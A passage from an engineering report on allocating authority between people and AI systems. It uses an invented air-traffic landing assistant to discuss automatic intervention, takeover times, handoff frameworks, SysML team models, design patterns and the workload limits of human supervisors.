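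The model needs four probabilities:

- d, that the computer detects a real danger;
- n, that it recognises that the driver is not braking;
- r, that the driver brakes in time after a warning;
- f, that it reports a danger when the situation is safe.

If the two judgements fail independently of each other, then

accidents prevented by a warning = d × n × r

accidents prevented by automatic braking = d × n

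false interventions in safe situations = f × n.

Inagaki and Sheridan give no values, so the figures here are made up. Let d be 0.95, n 0.98, r 0.8 and f 0.02.

| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 74.5% | 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% |
| False interventions in safe situations | 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96% | 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96% |

Automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because some drivers ignore warnings or respond too late. Both produce the same number of false interventions, but false braking may cause a rear-end collision, while a false warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system.

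The computer can also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. A warning would then be confusing, while automatic braking would only make the car brake harder than the driver expected. Inagaki and Sheridan think this error would be rare, because a modern car can easily sense whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal.

False interventions matter a great deal when danger is rare. Suppose there are 100,000 situations in which the driver is not braking, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. In the 100 dangerous situations, automatic braking prevents about 93.1 accidents, 18.6 more than the 74.5 that warnings prevent. In the 99,900 safe ones, the computer brakes unnecessarily 1,958 times, or about 105 times for each additional accident it prevents.

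Whether this is worth it depends on how bad each outcome is. Let p be the share of situations that are dangerous. Automatic action does less harm overall than a warning if

harm of an accident ÷ extra harm of a false intervention > (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × d × (1 − r)).

The extra harm is the harm of false braking minus the harm of a false warning. The probability n cancels out because both kinds of support depend on it equally.

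| Assumptions | An accident must be at least this many times worse |
|---|---|
| As above | 105 |
| Danger in 1 situation in 100 | 10 |
| False alarms in 0.2% of safe situations | 11 |
| Drivers respond in time to 95% of warnings | 421 |

Giving the machine authority to act is therefore worthwhile when danger is fairly common, false alarms are rare and people often fail to respond to warnings in time. Engineers can reduce false alarms by letting the computer gather information for longer, but the warning then comes later and fewer drivers can respond to it. Fewer false alarms and later warnings both strengthen the case for automatic action.

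In the landing system, the better choice between alerting the controller and letting the AI act could change within a minute. If two aircraft are two minutes from losing their minimum separation, the controller will probably respond to an alert, and there is little to gain from letting the AI act. If they are 50 seconds away and the pilot needs 45 seconds to slow down, the controller has five seconds to notice the alert, decide and speak.

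### When the person is about to act wrongly

Inagaki and Sheridan's second case is a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. The computer infers the driver's intention, for example from frequent glances at the side mirror, then checks the traffic. It can warn the driver or resist the manoeuvre. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, distinguishes two kinds of resistance. Soft protection lets the driver override the computer, for instance by pushing harder against a stiffened steering wheel, while hard protection prevents this by ignoring the steering input for a while.

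The equations have the same form as before. A support prevents an accident if the computer detects both the driver's intention and the danger, and the driver then gives up the manoeuvre. Hard protection doesn't require the driver to give up. In this made-up example, the computer detects 90 percent of intentions and 95 percent of dangers. Drivers give up after 80 percent of warnings and 90 percent of soft interventions, and the false alarm rate is again 2 percent.

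| Support | Accidents prevented | Effect on safe lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 68.4% | 1.8% bring a false warning |
| Soft protection | 77.0% | 1.8% need extra force |
| Hard protection | 85.5% | The car blocks 1.8% |

The computer may also wrongly infer that a driver intends to change lanes. This error is more likely than failing to detect a pressed brake pedal, because the computer has to infer the intention early. A warning would then annoy the driver, but a driver who is not turning the wheel may never notice that it has stiffened.

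Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai used a driving simulator to compare warnings with automatic action, both for braking and for preventing unsafe lane changes. When drivers disregarded the warnings, automatic action prevented more accidents in both cases. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, in which the computer blocks the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so it never blocked a safe lane change. Drivers would probably be even less willing to accept a real system that sometimes did.

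The landing AI cannot block an instruction that the controller speaks over the radio. If she sent instructions by data link, soft protection could require her to press the button a second time when the AI predicts a conflict. Hard protection would be a poor choice because the AI has no access to what pilots have told her.

### The case for human final authority

Many designers believe that people must keep final authority over automation because they are responsible for safety. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki quotes, requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. A vehicle that brakes automatically does not fully fit that rule. The driver may also know something that the sensors miss, and may be held responsible for an automated decision.

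Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority is of little use to a person who has no time to exercise it, and that it may be unwise to blame that person afterwards. They suggest combining the two kinds of transfer, so that the machine can take control and the person can take it back. Guidelines from Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project also state that a driver must be able to override an assistance system, and that control should pass smoothly to the driver when the system reaches its limits.

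Another objection is that drivers may pay less attention if they expect the car to save them. Inagaki reports that this concern led to emergency braking systems in Japan that reduced the damage from a collision instead of avoiding it. He doubts that drivers would rely on a system that avoids collisions, because it acts only in rare emergencies and for a few seconds, too briefly for them to do anything useful with the time. He bases this on reasoning rather than measurement. In the model, with the braking figures above, 25.5 percent of dangerous situations end in an accident with warnings and 6.9 percent with automatic braking, so drivers would have to fail to brake 3.7 times as often before their reliance cancelled the benefit.

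For the landing system, a sensible compromise would be for the AI to send a speed reduction only when too little time remains for the controller to respond. She could cancel the reduction, and her employer would be responsible for it.

### How long to wait for an answer

A machine that asks a person for a decision needs a rule for what to do if the person doesn't answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* how two simple rules failed in Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that their research group used in 2000. Each assistant handled chores for one person, such as rescheduling a meeting when its user was late. The first version learned from examples when to ask the user, but if the user did not answer, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which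 the assistant decided for itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with transfer-of-control strategies, planned sequences in which the agent can ask, wait, gain time or decide. They write "H(5)A" for asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the agent decide. D stands for a step that gains time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes.

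The model compares strategies using estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to answer at each moment, how much waiting harms the team, and the penalty for getting more time. The value of an answer is the quality of the decision minus the harm from waiting for it. A strategy's expected value is the average over all the times at which the answer might come. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a score of 14.8 to deciding at once, 41.9 to asking first and then deciding, and −277 to waiting indefinitely.

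The best moment to stop waiting follows from considering one more second. The benefit of that second is the chance that the person answers during it, multiplied by how much better the person's decision would be. The cost is the amount by which the waiting cost rises. If that cost rises faster and faster, the agent should wait as long as

response rate × (quality of person's decision − quality of agent's decision) > rise in waiting cost per second.

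Scerri and colleagues work through a version in which the waiting cost after t seconds is ωe^(ωt), where ω sets how fast it grows. Let ρ be the response rate, β the quality of the person's decision and α the quality of the agent's. The two sides of the inequality are then equal at

T = ln(ρ(β − α) ÷ ω²) ÷ ω.

Suppose the landing AI needs approval for an unusual speed instruction, and may send a cautious reduction if it gets no answer. The controller takes 20 seconds to answer on average, so ρ is 0.05 per second. Her decision is worth 40 points more than the AI's. With ω at 0.1, waiting 30 seconds loses 2 points, but waiting 60 seconds loses 40. The AI should therefore wait ln(0.05 × 40 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 0.1 = 53 seconds. She has a 93 percent chance of answering by then.

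If she is busier and takes 60 seconds on average to answer, the best wait falls to 42 seconds, and the chance that she answers in that time falls to 50 percent. The best wait is shorter for a slower person because each further second is less likely to bring an answer.

The formula assumes that a person who has been silent for 50 seconds is as likely to answer in the next second as someone who has just received the question. In a control room, a long silence may mean the controller has not seen the request. A "seen, working on it" button would let the AI distinguish this from a controller who is still working on an answer.

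Acting to give a person more time to answer is worthwhile only if the action reduces the harm from waiting by more than the harm it causes. It helps most when the person is moderately likely to answer, because the extra time is wasted if an answer is very unlikely and unnecessary if one is about to come. In the earlier example of an aircraft closing at 30 knots on the one ahead, slowing it by 10 knots would give the controller three minutes instead of two to consider a larger change.

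No single strategy is best in every situation. If the harm from waiting rises steadily and the chance of an answer stays the same, waiting indefinitely can be best. When Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70 percent of cases.

The revised assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and did not repeat the earlier serious mistakes. Users could also set limits, such as forbidding an assistant to act alone in the five minutes before a meeting. These results are encouraging but weak evidence for air traffic control, because the developers were among the ten users and did not run the old and new versions side by side, and a badly rescheduled meeting does little harm. The model also treats each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues point out that a person who receives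 many requests is less likely to answer any one of them promptly. This would affect a controller who has to check 30 unusual speed instructions in an hour.

### Giving control back to a driver

Automated driving has the most measurements of how quickly people take control back from a machine. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time ran from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

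| Comparison within studies | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long instead of short time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Request by sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes and for sound each rest on five or fewer studies.

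The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment when the automation reaches its limit. Drivers with a longer budget take over more slowly, probably in part because they have more time, so a slow takeover is not necessarily bad. Liang (2025) also associates longer budgets with better performance after the takeover. Zhang and colleagues cite Radlmayr and Bengler's earlier review of eleven studies, which found the same. Zhang and colleagues' own analysis cannot confirm this because it covered takeover time, not takeover quality, as Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving*.

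Allowing 2.72 seconds would be a serious mistake, because the figure is an average of averages, and Martens and Zhang warn that individual drivers can take much longer. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82. In one study with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier reviews that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds apparently adequate. The time allowed has to suit slow responders, because they are the most likely to crash.

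People can take control before they understand the situation. A driver, for example, can brake within three seconds without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane. Similarly, the landing controller could press "I have speeds" within three seconds, but at the checking speed assumed earlier, she needs 20 seconds to look at all eight aircraft, so the specification above allows 30. To make the acknowledgement more demanding, designers could require her to mark the aircraft that needs the next instruction and have the AI keep issuing speeds until she does. This would add work at a busy moment, so they would have to test whether it helps.

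UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires the car to start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre.

A broader regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving systems in general. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if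 more than one-fifth of them do.

The FIA, the international motoring federation, reports in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the new rules require clear guidance for users on how a system works and its limits. The FIA also wants regulators to define the role of the "fallback user" clearly and to avoid making users responsible while the system is driving. A handoff specification for a car should therefore state when control and responsibility each pass between the system and the user.

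### Rules for changing who leads

The Dynamic Authority Reversal framework has four states and is meant to provide general rules for handoffs in work such as medicine and public administration. Frimpong, Tawk and Mamuti (2025) presented it in *Human AI Handovers*, and *Human–AI Handovers* (2026) describes it in detail.

| State | How decisions take effect | Possible use in the landing system |
|---|---|---|
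| Human leads | A person approves, changes or rejects the AI's advice | The controller sets the landing order |
| AI leads | The AI's decision takes effect unless a person overrides it in time | The AI issues routine speeds |
| Co-leadership | A documented procedure combines both inputs, and neither party can act alone | Both must agree before an aircraft gets a gap |
| Mutual override | Either party can halt the process until someone resolves the problem | Either can stop a change to the landing order |

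Four kinds of trigger move a decision between states. If the AI outperforms people by a set margin for long enough, authority can move towards the AI. If a case is unfamiliar or depends on context the AI lacks, authority moves towards the person. A risk above a set limit, or a legal or ethical constraint, halts the process or returns it to the person.

The framework uses hysteresis to stop authority from switching back and forth. In one example, the AI must be 7 points better than people to take the lead, but keeps it until its advantage falls to 3. Suppose the AI's advantage in five successive months is 4, 8, 4, 6 and 2 points. A single threshold of 5 would change the leader four times, while the two thresholds would change it twice. A timer forces a human review after a maximum period in any state. A log called the Reversal Register records the state, the trigger, the thresholds and what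 each party did. A committee sets the thresholds and settles disputes about them.

*Human–AI Handovers* illustrates the rules with an invented radiology department. At first, radiologists decide every case. An audit of 500 routine chest X-rays then finds that the AI is 8 percent more accurate when its confidence exceeds 0.95, so its diagnosis in such cases now goes on record unless a radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds. In a later case, the AI's confidence is 0.97, but the patient has a history of unusual symptoms, so the system suspends the diagnosis and a radiologist takes over.

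The 60-second rule counts no response as approval, so a radiologist who is busy with another scan would approve the diagnosis without having seen it. The radiologist would still be accountable under the framework for missing a detectable error. Requiring an acknowledgement would solve this but would also lose much of the time saved.

The boundaries between leadership states are not always clear. The basic landing system, in which the AI proposes an order and the controller approves it, fits both the description of human leadership and one definition of co-leadership. Mutual override suits a diagnosis that can wait, but aircraft keep moving while people resolve a disagreement, so the landing system would need a rule for the meantime, such as keeping the last approved order and letting the controller issue all speed instructions.

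There is no evidence yet that the framework improves decisions. *Human–AI Handovers* offers ten propositions for others to test, including that shifting authority produces better decisions than fixed roles and that review timers reduce over-reliance. *Prescribing Partnership* reports test results for a different set of rules, which delegate work according to the AI's uncertainty and how critical the task is. In clinical coding (assigning standard codes to medical records), the system scored 0.82 against 0.74 on F1, which penalises both missed and wrong codes, and reduced effort by 45 percent. These results support delegating clinical coding in this way, but they do not show whether a person could safely take over a stream of moving aircraft.

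## Recording the team in the system model

The landing system now has an authority table, a map of its decision loops and a specification for handing over speed control. Developers will build the software from the project's requirements and architecture, so the decisions about the team have to appear there too.

Suppose the handoff specification allows the controller 30 seconds to take back speed control. During development, a programmer changes a timer so that the alarm goes to the supervisor after 20 seconds. The training course still teaches 30 seconds, and the safety evidence is still based on that figure. Nobody notices the mismatch until supervisors start getting alarms about controllers who are following their training.

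Copying by hand causes much of this drift. *Digital requirements engineering with an INCOSE-derived SysML meta-model* (Wheaton and Herber, 2024) observes that traditional requirements tools do not readily access the architecture model, so engineers often duplicate parts of it ad hoc, and the copies lose detail and connections. Model-based systems engineering replaces the copies with one linked model from which engineers produce diagrams and documents. If the 30 seconds is stored once, changing it updates every diagram that uses it.

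Leaving people out of the system model is risky. Miller, in *Human Representation Taxonomy for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, warns that modelling lets a project make design decisions earlier, possibly without insight into how people will affect the result. Tom McDermott, in *SE in the Era of Human-Machine Teaming*, expects most accidents to start with a person or machine misinterpreting information, which then causes errors in transferring control or authority. He offers no data for this forecast, but it is a reason to model the information that goes with a handoff as well as the handoff itself.

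### What the standard language can record

Most such models use the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), which the standards consortium Object Management Group (OMG) first published in 2007. According to OMG (2025), the language represents a system's requirements, structure and behaviour, and the cases engineers use to verify it. Version 2.0 became a formal standard in September 2025. OMG's *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025) describes two changes that help with drift. Engineers can read and edit the same model as text or as diagrams, and other software can query and update it through a standard interface.

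The diagrams below have their version 1 names.

| Diagram | What it shows | Use in the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Block definition | Parts and their properties | The controller, the AI, the radar and the radio |
| Activity | Steps, with a lane for each agent | Finding a place for an unexpected aircraft |
| State machine | Modes, and what causes a change of mode | AI off, AI recommends, AI issues speeds |
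| Sequence | Messages in order, with time limits | Returning speed control to the controller |
| Requirement | Requirements and what they are linked to | The 30-second limit and its test |

Guyton, Kuhlken and Lowe (2025) give a detailed example of these diagrams in *Task Analysis*. They first list the scenarios the system must handle, then allocate each function to people, software or both, and finally analyse each task. If the allocation can change during operation, the model includes the conditions for changing it and for returning to the default. Each task has a block with properties such as the information the operator needs, the information she has, and what else she is doing at the time. Engineers can export these properties to a spreadsheet, so a controller or trainer can check them without learning SysML.

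One of their sequence diagrams shows three ways to adjust the same setting. At level 4 of automation, the system offers two choices. At level 5 it offers one recommendation, and at level 6 it makes the change unless the user vetoes it within 5 seconds. The version of the scale described earlier puts a single suggestion at level 4, so the level number alone is ambiguous. From the diagram, a developer can see who sends which message and how long the system waits.

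SysML is weaker at describing the team. Watson, Rusnock and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Centered Design Using System Modeling Language*, point out that SysML models typically show users and operators as actors outside the system. An engineer who models the controller this way will specify the messages between the controller and the AI, but may never specify the controller's workload or training. Menshenin and Pinquié (2024) argue for putting users inside the system boundary, and they place healthcare professionals there in a model of a medical product.

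Even with the controller inside the boundary, SysML has no built-in way to distinguish an agent that must do a task from one that may do it or one that is accountable for it. If an engineer allocates "issue speed instructions" to both the AI and the controller, a developer can't tell from the allocation which of them has to act. Engineers can add their own kinds of element to the language, and a shared set of these additions is called an extension.

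### An extension for human-AI teams

*Applying a Systems Modeling Language Extension to Human–AI Team Design* (Miller and Todd, 2026) presents the Agent-Oriented Systems Modeling Language and Method, a language extension and modelling process for teams of human and AI agents and their high-level interactions. Miller and other colleagues developed the approach in two earlier publications, which set out its elements and steps.

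*Towards a Meta-Model to Specify and Design Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, Miller and McGuirl, 2019) describes the elements. The team has goals, and agents play roles to achieve them. Each role consists of duties, such as maintaining a heading, which agents fulfil with their capabilities. The paper calls these duties "responsibilities", but doesn't use the word to mean answering for the outcome. Since goals are linked to roles rather than directly to agents, the designer can compare several teams without rewriting the goals.

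Miller, McGuirl and colleagues (2020), in *Systems modeling language extension to support modeling of human‐agent teams*, turn this into a three-step process.

1. Analyse an existing system to find its goals, roles and duties. At the same time, put together a team of people and artificial agents with useful capabilities.
2. Allocate each duty to an agent by matching duties to capabilities.
3. Check the result with an extended form of the interdependence table from coactive design, and specify how the agents will help each other.

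Schneider and colleagues tried their version on a hypothetical reconnaissance flight without reliable GPS. They defined six roles with 23 duties, five of which belonged to more than one role. The team had 27 capabilities and consisted of a pilot, a sensor operator and three artificial agents. They wrote scenarios separately and checked whether the team could carry out every task in them. In one row of their table, the autopilot can follow a search route and understand the terrain, but only the pilot can understand the threats, so they required a way for the pilot to constrain the autopilot's route. They also found missing interfaces between an artificial agent and a person.

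Finding a missing interface on paper is useful, but the method's developers found this one themselves, in an invented mission, and did not compare the result with what an ordinary SysML model or a careful reviewer would have found. They built the method for student projects at the Air Force Institute of Technology, so the students' experience is some evidence that people can learn it.

The 2019 version has no separate element for authority. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) makes authority an explicit property for teams that develop software. It distinguishes the authority to carry out a task, to break it into subtasks, to start new tasks, and to reconfigure the collaboration, including who takes part. The authority to reconfigure covers much of what this report calls change authority. An agent's authority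 depends on the task, the context and how the team is working, so the same AI can have more authority in steady traffic than after an unexpected landing request.

Hasan and colleagues then combine the four permissions into five levels of autonomy, which loses information. Four yes-or-no permissions allow 16 combinations, but the five levels cover only four, because the two lowest levels both grant no permissions. No level fits the supervisor in the landing system, who may switch the AI on or off but never spaces aircraft. Recording the permissions separately is safer. Even then, "may reconfigure" would have to be split in two for the controller, who may stop the AI from issuing speeds but may not start it. Hasan and colleagues illustrate their scheme on one tool for analysing software requirements and have not tested whether it improves a team's design.

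### From a table row to a test

An engineer could record the authority table's row on speed instructions as a task element with the following properties. The details are made up.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | Issue speed instructions to arriving aircraft |
| Applies in mode | AI issues speeds |
| Must do it | AI |
| May also do it | Controller |
| Answers for it | Controller |

Two agents may give the same pilot a speed, so the model needs an interaction that prevents them from contradicting each other. A sequence diagram could show the controller taking over one aircraft.

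1. The controller selects the aircraft and presses "take".
2. The AI cancels any speed instruction to that aircraft that it has not yet sent.
3. The screen marks the aircraft as hers and shows the last speed the AI sent.
4. The controller gives the pilot a new speed by radio.
5. The AI sends that aircraft no speeds until she hands it back.

Two requirements follow: "When the controller takes an aircraft, the AI shall cancel all unsent speed instructions to it and confirm this on the screen within 1 second." "After confirming, the AI shall send the aircraft no speed instructions until the controller returns it."

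A takeover is most dangerous when the controller presses "take" just as an instruction is about to go out. Testers could run 300 takeovers, including 100 with an instruction due in the same second as the button press. The software passes if every confirmation arrives in time and no instruction goes out after a confirmation. This verifies the software, but a busy controller may still forget to press "take" before she speaks. Measuring how often that happens requires a trial with controllers.

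The engineer links both requirements to the task, the sequence diagram and the test. If the air traffic organisation later agrees to answer for routine speeds, someone changes the "answers for it" entry and follows the links to find what else needs revising.

Engineers can also query the model for problems. A query for tasks that one agent must do but another is accountable for would return the authority table's rows for speed instructions and the hourly number of arrivals. A query for tasks that no agent is required to do would return the task of noticing that a pilot has not complied. No query of this kind would find the double bind over the landing order, because the controller is named in both fields.

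### Team design patterns

Building such a model takes time, and early in a project designers may still be deciding what kind of team they want. A team design pattern is a reusable description of one arrangement, usually a diagram with a page of text. It shows who does the work, who supervises, and what passes between them, and may list expected advantages and drawbacks. In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*, Van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues proposed building a library of these patterns. According to an online collection at TU Delft, a pattern can also be destructive, so a library can warn designers about arrangements to avoid.

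*Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues, 2023) presents three patterns derived from a workshop. Each of four groups of about six people mapped a team for one use case: firefighting, repair work, wildlife monitoring or emotional care for children. The organisers kept patterns that fitted at least one use case other than their original one.

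| Pattern | How the work is divided | Use it when |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, human performer | The AI offers options, and the person decides and gives feedback | The person must concentrate on other work, or can judge options but not think of enough of them |
| AI performer, human assistant | The AI works alone and asks for help when it needs it | Resources are limited and the person need make only some of the decisions |
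| AI performer, human validator | The AI works alone and the person checks its information | There is too much information for a person to process, or the AI's work needs ethical supervision |

The basic landing system follows the pattern of an AI adviser with a human performer. This pattern suits people who cannot think of enough options, but a licensed controller usually can, so the AI may help her less than it would help a trainee. The pattern also assumes that the AI's recommendations improve with her feedback. She would need time to give that feedback, and an AI that changes after testing may no longer meet the requirements it was tested against.

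Van Zoelen and colleagues report that few experts from the four fields attended, so the patterns may overlook practical constraints. They also report that nobody had evaluated the patterns in working systems. Fitting several use cases shows that a pattern is general, but not that teams using it do well.

Designers can also choose a pattern by what it demands of people and equipment. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns, from one operator steering a robot in real time to a full human-machine team. Real-time control needs a reliable connection and an operator who knows what is happening now. If the person gives detailed instructions beforehand, the connection matters less, but the person must foresee the situations the machine will meet. In the paper's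 example, a weapon that searches for radars gets its instructions up to two hours before it attacks. With a shorter search time, the operator doesn't have to predict as far ahead.

The earlier proposal to approve a range of routine speeds in advance is control of this kind. It would suit steady arrivals but not a landing request that nobody can foresee in detail. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise using the more complex patterns only for a compelling reason, because they are harder to design and test and make it harder to say who is responsible.

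### Three patterns for uncrewed boats

In a 2026 study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Van Tuijn and colleagues compared patterns for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They began with two patterns that kept the same level of automation throughout the decision loop. In uniform task delegation, the automation proposes tasks and the person selects one. In uniform goal delegation, the person sets goals, and the automation generates and carries out the tasks, so the person can intervene only once a task has begun.

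The researchers built an interface for each pattern. Two experts in naval operations tried both in a three-step scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts did not clearly prefer either pattern throughout, and each had strengths in different situations. The researchers then designed a third pattern, which varies the automation by stage, and gave it a new interface. Two other experts judged this pattern in a similar way. The right-hand column below adapts the idea to the landing system.

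| Stage | Mixed naval pattern | Possible landing version |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The automation gathers and filters data, and the person can see the details | The AI tracks arrivals, and the controller adds what she hears by radio |
| Orient | The automation interprets the data and gives reasons, and the person can check unfiltered views | The AI predicts arrival times, and the controller judges urgency |
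| Decide | The automation ranks actions, and the person can create others | The AI recommends an order, and the controller can move any aircraft |
| Act | The automation carries out routine manoeuvres but needs approval for critical ones | The AI issues routine speeds but needs approval for unusual ones |

Van Tuijn and colleagues expect the mixed pattern to reduce workload while keeping people in charge of important actions. The drawbacks they list are that operators may lose track of who is in control or rely too much on automation that has already interpreted the data for them, and that developers have more modes to build.

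The paper's abstract states that the evaluation "confirmed" that mixed patterns best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities. Four experts are too few to support such a strong conclusion, especially since the two who judged the mixed pattern were not the two who had compared the uniform ones. Two people choosing between two options at random would agree half the time. The paper reports no measurements of speed, errors or workload, and its conclusion states that the claims for the mixed pattern still need a full evaluation.

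Expert judgement is still useful at this stage. An experienced officer can spot an action that regulations forbid, or a decision that needs information missing from the screen, and one expert may be enough to reject a design. Experts are much worse at predicting how often they would miss an automation error after several hours on watch.

The pattern is also ambiguous in a way that affects safety. Its main description allows critical actions only after human approval, but a more detailed description of the interaction also lets the automation go ahead after "the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". If the operator is too busy to respond, the second description therefore permits an action that the first would block. An engineer who draws a state machine has to decide which state the system enters when the time runs out. In the landing system, an instruction for an unusual speed should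 stay unsent, unless it is the cautious speed reduction the designers have already authorised for emergencies.

### Choosing between a pattern and a model

A pattern is enough while designers are comparing arrangements, explaining one to controllers or building a prototype they may throw away. It may also be enough for a small tool that only gives advice, has one user and rarely changes. A full model is worth building when several groups depend on the same details, authority can move during operation, or a regulator will want to trace a safety requirement to its test.

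The cost depends largely on how often the design changes. In a made-up project, building the model takes 150 hours. Each later change takes 4 hours if people have to update separate documents and 1 hour if they use the model. The model starts to save time after

150 ÷ (4 − 1) = 50 changes.

A landing system could easily go through 50 changes before it enters service, but a short research trial probably would not. The calculation excludes the harm caused when someone forgets to copy a change, which could matter more than the hours for an air traffic system.

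There is little evidence on the real savings. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (Pennington, 2024) reports benefits from doing a hazard analysis in SysML instead of in documents, but it is a single case study of an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one. Staff may also need training, especially in SysML version 2. OMG launched its certification programme for that version only in June 2026 (OMG, 2026).

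The landing project could start with the adviser and mixed patterns and show both to controllers. Once it has chosen a pattern, it could model the tasks that involve a handoff or a mismatch between authority and responsibility, and leave the rest in the authority table until developers need them. For each modelled task, the model should also include the time the controller needs and the time she has, because a duty can have an owner, an interface and a test and still take more time than she has.

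## Checking that people can supervise what they are given

People and organisations have authority only on paper if they lack the time, information or skill to use it. For example, the office that has overseen the US military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a US Government Accountability Office finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

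A designer can check each condition separately. The right-hand column gives invented results of these checks for the controller who must approve 30 unusual speed instructions an hour.

| Condition | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Multiply the number of decisions by the time each takes, and compare the total with the time free in the busiest hour | 30 × 8 seconds = 4 minutes, and she has 6 |
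| Information | Mix faulty outputs with sound ones, show them on the working display, and count the faulty ones the person finds | She finds 17 of 20, and the three she misses all depend on wind data that the screen leaves out |
| Skill | Have the person do the task without the AI, to the standard expected of someone who does it daily | She spaces 12 simulated arrivals by hand and keeps them all at least 5 nautical miles apart |

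Someone who misses a faulty output may lack either information or skill. To find out which, the designer can repeat the test with the missing data on the screen. If the controller now finds all 20 faulty outputs, she needs a different display rather than retraining.

The time check is the easiest to get wrong, because an hourly total doesn't show when requests arrive. Their timing matters most when one person supervises several agents.

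### Fan-out

Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a quick way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. The estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working well again.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

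If an AI agent can work alone for 30 minutes and each intervention takes 4 minutes, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 4 + 1 = 8.5, or eight whole agents. The 1 is added to count the agent that the person is dealing with while the others work.

The estimate is usually too high because it assumes that each agent needs help just as the person becomes free, so no agent waits. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators of several uncrewed aircraft, added waiting time to the formula, including the time lost when an operator fails to notice that an aircraft needs attention. Designers may also forget that before helping an agent, a person has to recall what it was doing. If that takes 2 minutes, each intervention takes 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to six agents.

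Neglect time also varies with the work. An agent that needs help every 30 minutes on familiar tasks might need it every 5 minutes on unfamiliar ones, which would reduce the fan-out from eight to two. The estimate is still useful as an upper limit. If a plan gives one person ten agents and the fan-out is three, the designer can reject the plan without further analysis.

### Waiting for a decision

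Queueing theory gives a better estimate because it includes the waiting. Suppose each AI agent asks for a decision every 30 minutes on average, and a review takes 4 minutes on average. Then

share of time busy = number of agents × 4 ÷ 30

average wait = share of time busy × 4 minutes ÷ (1 − share of time busy).

| Agents | Reviewer busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 3 minutes |
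| 5 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 7 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 8 | 107% | Keeps growing |

Going from five agents to seven increases the work by 40 percent but makes the wait seven times as long. This is because requests sometimes arrive in clusters, and a reviewer who is busy 93 percent of the time has little time to catch up.

The figures assume that requests arrive at random, that review times vary widely around the average (following an exponential distribution), and that agents keep working and sending requests while earlier ones wait. They are also long-run averages, so during an eight-hour shift that starts with an empty queue, the average wait with seven agents would be well below 56 minutes.

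The results depend heavily on what agents are assumed to do while they wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, seven agents keep the reviewer busy only 72 percent of the time, and requests wait about 5 minutes. Each agent is then idle for almost a quarter of the time, which may be acceptable for agents that write software. Aircraft can't stop, so a landing system has to avoid long queues in some other way.

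The reviewer in this example also has no other duties and never needs time to catch up. If every review took 6 minutes instead of 4, reviewing the work of five agents would take the whole hour and the queue would keep growing.

### Agents built on language models

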